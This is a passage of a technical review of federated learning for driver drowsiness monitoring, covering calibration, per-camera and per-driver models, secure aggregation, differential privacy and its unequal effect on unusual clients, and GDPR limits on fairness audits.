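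Calibration, such as setting the threshold at half the driver's normal eyelid opening, needs less data, but it can go wrong if the driver is already tired. A driver whose eyes open 10 mm when rested should get a warning at 5 mm. If the opening averages 7 mm during calibration, the threshold becomes 3.5 mm, so the eyes have to close much further before the driver gets a warning. Checking for implausible values wouldn't catch the mistake, because 7 mm is normal for some people and lies within Euro NCAP's required range of 6 to 12 mm.

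Calibrating over many trips helps a driver who is sometimes rested, especially if the car uses the driver's widest typical eye opening instead of the average, but it doesn't help someone with an untreated sleep disorder who is tired on every trip. Some warnings, such as an alarm when the eyes stay closed for several seconds, should therefore not depend on the calibration.

Sharing a car causes the opposite error. Suppose a driver whose eyes open 12 mm does 90% of the driving and one whose eyes open 6 mm does the rest. The average is 11.4 mm and the threshold is 5.7 mm, so the second driver sets off the alarm by narrowing their eyes by 5%. The car could recalibrate at the start of every trip, but that would make it more likely to calibrate on a tired driver. A profile linked to a personal key avoids both problems as long as people use their own keys.

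The table compares calibration with two other ways of adapting the system.

| | Calibration | One model per camera type | One model per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from a new driver | Some mostly alert driving | Nothing | Labelled alert and drowsy episodes |
| What it can correct | Simple differences, such as eyelid opening | Differences in image processing and camera angle | In principle, any consistent difference |
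| Main danger | It accepts habitual fatigue as normal | Rare cameras have too little data | It learns from too few or wrong labels |
| What needs testing | One model at many settings | One model per camera type | A different model for every driver |

For a new driver, calibration on top of a shared model is probably the most practical choice, with a separate model for a camera type only where tests show that the shared one does worse. A model per driver makes more sense for a professional who drives one vehicle for years and agrees to supply labelled recordings. That model may still fail for a colleague who borrows the vehicle, as FedADAS's results on other cars' data suggest.

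### Testing and maintaining many versions

A safety test of one model is weak evidence about another that has since trained on different data. A carmaker with eight camera-specific models could repeat the EU's ten-person drowsiness test for each one. With a personal model in each of 100,000 cars, it would need a million participant tests, and the models would keep changing afterwards. Ten people may also be too few. If a model works badly for 5% of the population, a test needs 59 drivers to be fairly sure of including one of them. Eight models would then need 472 driver tests, although the same people could drive several cars.

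Calibration is much easier to test than a personal network because only a few numbers can change. A developer can run the same model with the normal eyelid opening set to 6 mm, 7 mm and so on up to 12 mm, and forbid any setting outside the tested range. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers has too many possible states to check this way. For personal networks, a carmaker would have to test the adaptation procedure by applying it to many held-out drivers and measuring how often it makes their results worse. Each car could also keep the tested shared model and return to it if the personal one does worse, but this comparison again requires labelled clips.

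Updates add more work when each car has its own output layer. If the shared layers change, that output layer may no longer fit the features it receives, and the car would then have to retrain it. To investigate an episode the system missed, engineers would also need a record of the exact version the car was running that day.

### Small clusters

Dividing a fleet into clusters also divides its data. If 10,000 labelled drowsy clips are split by eight camera types and five groups of drivers, the resulting 40 clusters have 250 clips each on average, and the rarest may have almost none. For a linear model, part of Ghosh and colleagues' upper bound on IFCA's error grows in inverse proportion to the smallest cluster's share of clients. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, this part grows tenfold. It would grow only about threefold if the server knew from the start which cluster each client belonged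 to. It may therefore be hardest to train a separate model for the drivers who most need one.

Which cluster a driver belongs to can also reveal something about the driver. Suppose 5% of drivers have a medical condition that makes their eyelids droop. If 80% of them choose model C, along with 5% of everyone else, a driver who chooses C has a 46% chance of having the condition. In IFCA, each client sends its choice to the server, so the server could make this inference.

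HDC-FL requires personal output layers to leave the car, where they can be just as revealing. In one of Dehghanpour and colleagues' tests with rotated images, a client had the same rotation as the client with the most similar output layer 75% of the time, compared with 21% for a random client. Ditto avoids this particular exposure by keeping personal models in the car, and grouping cars by camera type reveals only what the carmaker already knows.

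## How privacy protection makes fairness harder to check and achieve

A carmaker needs information about a group of drivers to find out whether a model serves them badly, but federated learning is designed to keep that information in the car. Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues (2022), in *PrivFairFL*, call this an intrinsic conflict, because correcting a bias requires calculations over all clients' data, including who belongs to which group. Taik and colleagues add that the server usually has no demographic information and no record of what happens after the model makes a prediction. A carmaker that protects its customers' privacy well may therefore never learn that its system fails for some of them.

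### What an update can reveal

A car's update to the model can reveal information about the images that stay in the car, because the update depends on them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict words. Common networks for this task have at least one adjustable number per word that changes only if the user typed that word, so anyone who sees the update can list the user's recent words. Images can leak too, and *SecureDrive-FL* cites attacks that reconstructed training examples from updates. For a cabin camera, those examples could include the driver's face.

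### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server calculate the sum of the cars' numbers without seeing any single car's number. Every pair of cars agrees on a secret random mask, which one car adds to its value and the other subtracts. Car $k$ sends

$$y_k=x_k+\sum_{j\neq k}p_{kj},\qquad p_{kj}=-p_{jk}$$

where $x_k$ is its private value and $p_{kj}$ is the mask it shares with car $j$. Suppose three cars have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. With masks of 5, 2 and 4, they might send 7.2, −0.7 and −5.1. The masks cancel in the sum, which is 1.4. If a car loses its connection halfway, its masks no longer cancel, so the cars also hold encrypted pieces of each other's secrets, from which the server can rebuild the missing masks. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues still works if up to a third of the participants drop out.

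The server now has the average loss, 0.47, but cannot tell that one car has a loss of 0.9. This blocks any rule that treats clients individually. FedTOP could not rank clients by loss, Khoa and colleagues' filter could not compare one client's update with another's, and Sattler and colleagues' method could not split a fleet by the direction of each car's update.

Other methods, such as q-FedAvg, need only sums, since each car can calculate and mask both its weighted update and its number $h_k$. If cars also send the squares of their losses, the server can work out the variance between clients. It can also get a histogram if each car sends a list of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for its range of loss. The histogram shows how many cars have a high loss but not which cars, so the carmaker can't use it to find the cause of the high losses.

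Masked sums can also let the server compare women and men without revealing any driver's sex to the server. Each car sends four masked counts, the numbers of episodes and misses for women and for men, and the server sees only the totals across cars. A car that only a woman drives sends zeros for men. If the totals are 400 episodes and 120 misses for women, and 500 episodes and 75 misses for men, the miss rates are 30% and 15%.

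Exact totals can still expose someone. If a fleet has only one driver over 80, the total for that age group is that driver's record. Pentyala and colleagues therefore add random noise to the totals before releasing them. Clients split their numbers into random pieces and send these to several servers, which jointly calculate the noisy totals. In one arrangement with three servers, no server can reconstruct a client's numbers alone, but any two could by combining their pieces.

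### Differential privacy

Differential privacy measures how well such noise hides one person or one example. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one unit and any set of results $S$,

$$P(M(d)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(d')\in S)+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) uses $\varepsilon$ to limit how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right), the attacker's advantage is at most 0.46 for $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.96 for $\varepsilon=4$. For $\varepsilon=8$ the limit is 0.9993, so the guarantee still allows for an attacker who is almost always right.

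The unit of privacy protection, such as one training example or one driver, matters as much as $\varepsilon$. Pentyala and colleagues protect one training example. One drowsy episode changes a count by at most one, so for $\varepsilon=0.5$ the usual noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, which hardly affects a count of 120 missed episodes. Protecting all the data from a driver with up to 30 episodes would require noise 30 times as large, with a standard deviation of about 85.

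To protect a client's whole update, a round of federated averaging changes as follows:

1. Each car trains its copy and calculates its change to the model, $\Delta_k$.
2. If the change is larger than a limit $C$, the car shrinks it to that size. This step, called clipping, replaces $\Delta_k$ with $\Delta_k\min(1,\,C/\lVert\Delta_k\rVert)$.
3. The server adds up the clipped changes and adds random noise in proportion to $C$.
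4. An accounting formula updates the total $\varepsilon$, which grows with every round.

### Why clipping hurts unusual clients more

Suppose each car in the toy fleet takes one step per round and the clipping limit on the slope is 0.2. At $w=0.1$, the slope is 0.2 for A cars and −1.8 for B cars, so clipping leaves the A cars' slopes unchanged but shrinks the B cars' slopes by eight ninths, to −0.2. Even without noise, training then settles at $w\approx0.011$ instead of 0.1, and camera B's loss rises from 0.81 to 0.98. A limit of 1.8 would avoid this but would require nine times as much noise for the same privacy.

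Letting the clipping limit adapt to the data can make unfairness worse. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, estimated the average of data with 60% of the points near 0 and 40% near 1. As the estimate approached 0, the majority's gradients shrank and the limit shrank with them, until clipping turned the calculation into a majority vote. The estimate ended at 0, although the true average was 0.4.

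Clipping does less harm if clients' updates are similar. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) found that federated averaging with clipping can work surprisingly well even when clients' data differ a lot, partly because the updates become similar in several popular types of neural network. A carmaker could test for this similarity by comparing the sizes of updates from volunteers' cars with different cameras.

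### How unequal the losses are

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) first demonstrated the effect, mostly with centralised training. They trained a network on handwritten digits with only 500 examples of the digit 8. Privacy protection with $\varepsilon=6.23$ lowered accuracy on 8s from 97% to 77%, while accuracy on the well-represented 2s fell only from 99% to 98%. Clipping alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise. In a gender-prediction test where 500 of 30,000 face images showed darker-skinned people, accuracy also fell more for darker faces.

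Their federated test, on Reddit posts, gave less clear results. Privacy protection reduced accuracy for users with medium-sized vocabularies, made little difference for those with large ones, and raised accuracy for those with very small ones. Unusual clients therefore don't always lose the most accuracy.

*Enforcing fairness in private federated learning* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021) reports the federated experiment closest to a fleet with mixed cameras. Users' handwritten digits appeared in black pen on white paper, blue pen on white paper or white chalk on a blackboard. The gap in the table is the largest difference between a group's accuracy and overall accuracy. All runs with noise used $\varepsilon=2$. In FPFL, the method introduced in the paper, clients send error counts by group as protected sums. The server raises a penalty while any group's accuracy is too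 far from overall accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated training | 96.0% | 13.4 |
| With clipping | 94.6% | 16.6 |
| With clipping and noise | 80.7% | 40.9 |
| FPFL, no clipping or noise | 95.0% | 4.7 |
| FPFL with clipping and noise | 9.3% | 1.5 |
| Clipping and noise, larger simulated population | 95.1% | 15.7 |
| FPFL, same larger population | 90.3% | 7.4 |

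Clipping and noise together tripled the gap. FPFL also stopped working, because the noise made the error counts so inaccurate that its penalty often pushed the model in the wrong direction. It had the smallest gap in the table only because its model was equally useless for everyone, an extreme case of levelling down. It worked again when the researchers set the noise as if there were 100 times as many users (about 400,000) and had 2,000 instead of 100 take part in each round. A large carmaker might reach those numbers, but drivers with a rare camera would still be a small group among its users.

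On census data the effect was milder. Clipping and noise raised the gap in missed high earners from 12.1 to 14.8 points, and FPFL reduced it to 0.1 points at about the same accuracy. In a test by Duan and colleagues, gaps within clients rose from 0.019 without privacy protection to 0.076 at $\varepsilon=0.05$, while average accuracy stayed between 81% and 82%.

Rahman and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, used 13 real clients, European cities with 59 to 127 people each in the training data, to train a model that predicted HIV infection from a questionnaire. With $\varepsilon$ between 22 and 224, the model scored 0.63 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Stronger privacy lowered the score to 0.553 at $\varepsilon=8$ and 0.524 at $\varepsilon=4$. The study found no clear effect of privacy on differences between cities, but some cities had as few as four infected people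 in the test data, so it could easily have missed one.

Clients with little data can also get the weakest privacy protection when the protected unit is one record. In the study, a client with 59 people had an $\varepsilon$ of 93, whereas one with 10,000 would have had 5.2 with the same noise.

### Attempts to reduce the unequal effect

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to set a minimum for the clipping limit. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy for the worst class by more than ten percentage points compared with adaptive clipping without a minimum, and by five points compared with a fixed limit. This simple change should also work for clients' updates, but they tested it only with centralised training.

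Several federated methods also change the clipping rule. *FedFDP* (2024) adjusts clipping to balance privacy with fairness between clients. *PAC-DP* (2026) sets the clipping limit according to the level of privacy each client requires. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) bases the limit on the sizes of past updates. It reports better accuracy on three image datasets, but average accuracy does not measure whether unusual clients gained.

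*Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning* (2024) reports that privacy protection affects clients less unequally when similar clients share a model. However, its server groups clients by their individual updates and losses, which secure aggregation would hide. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) studies the limits in theory. It divides the extra error of a private and fair model into parts, including an added error from fairness that arises only because of privacy.

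### SecureDrive-FL

*SecureDrive-FL* applies these protections to driver monitoring. Its six clients each hold images of three to five drivers, from two public datasets with more than 50,000 images in total. During local training, the clients limit each image's influence and add noise. They then encrypt the largest components of their updates so that the server can add them up without decrypting them, and send the rest unencrypted.

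| Protection | Accuracy without attacks |
|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 93.8% |
| Encryption only | 95.8% |
| Clipping and noise only | 80.0% |
| Both (SecureDrive-FL) | 82.2% |

Encryption did not reduce accuracy, so clipping and noise account for the loss of about 12 points. They add little privacy. The paper emphasises $\varepsilon=4$ per round, but the total over 120 rounds is about 49, far above the level at which Rahman and colleagues' limit on an attacker becomes meaningless. The guarantee also covers only a single image, so a driver with hundreds of similar images gets even less protection.

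The paper gives no results per driver or per client. If the clients had equal numbers of test images, the average could have fallen by 11.6 points because every client lost 11.6, or because one client lost about 70 and the other five lost nothing. Results on each client's own validation images could have shown how the loss was distributed without revealing any driver's identity.

### Four ways to audit a fleet

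A carmaker could look for badly served groups in four ways:

| Audit | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary labels | Drivers who state their sex, age or skin type | Drivers who decline to answer |
| Consented test panel | Volunteers and labelled recordings | Rare features, and cameras not in the test |
| Protected group counts | A group label in each car, and noisy sums | Small groups, and groups nobody thought to define |
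| Equipment labels | The type of camera, cabin and software | Differences between people with the same equipment |

Only the panel can measure missed drowsiness reliably, because cars on the road have no record of when their drivers were actually drowsy. The other audits can count warnings and the false alarms drivers report.

Relying on voluntary labels can also make an audit underestimate how many drivers the system serves badly. Suppose it works badly for 20% of a group. If half of the well-served drivers answer the questionnaire but only a quarter of the badly served ones do, perhaps because they have switched the system off, the audit will give a rate of 11%.

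The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the audits more for some attributes than for others. Article 9 prohibits processing health data and data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A skin-type label would probably fall under this rule. Sex and age do not, but the carmaker still needs a legal basis under Article 6 to process them. *SecureDrive-FL* calls data on driver behaviour "sensitive personal data", which goes further than Article 9, although signs of a sleep disorder could count as health data.

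Consent must be freely given, and under Article 7 of the GDPR people can withdraw it at any time. Consent therefore suits a panel of paid volunteers better than a taxi firm that asks its own drivers. Protected counts still need a legal basis, because the car has to process the driver's label. Only the totals can fall outside the GDPR, and only if nobody can identify a person from them.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The exception probably doesn't help a carmaker, because Article 2 excludes systems covered by EU vehicle-safety law from most of the Act, including Article 10.

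Equipment labels raise the fewest legal difficulties because a camera's model number reveals no sensitive trait. However, a record linked to one car can still be personal data. Taik and colleagues note that developers can also define groups from general knowledge of the system, such as region or language. A carmaker could use equipment labels to find the cameras and cabins with the most false alarms, then recruit a varied panel of drivers to test those cars first. It would also have to test some cars with few reported false alarms, because a system that rarely gives warnings produces few false alarms but many misses.
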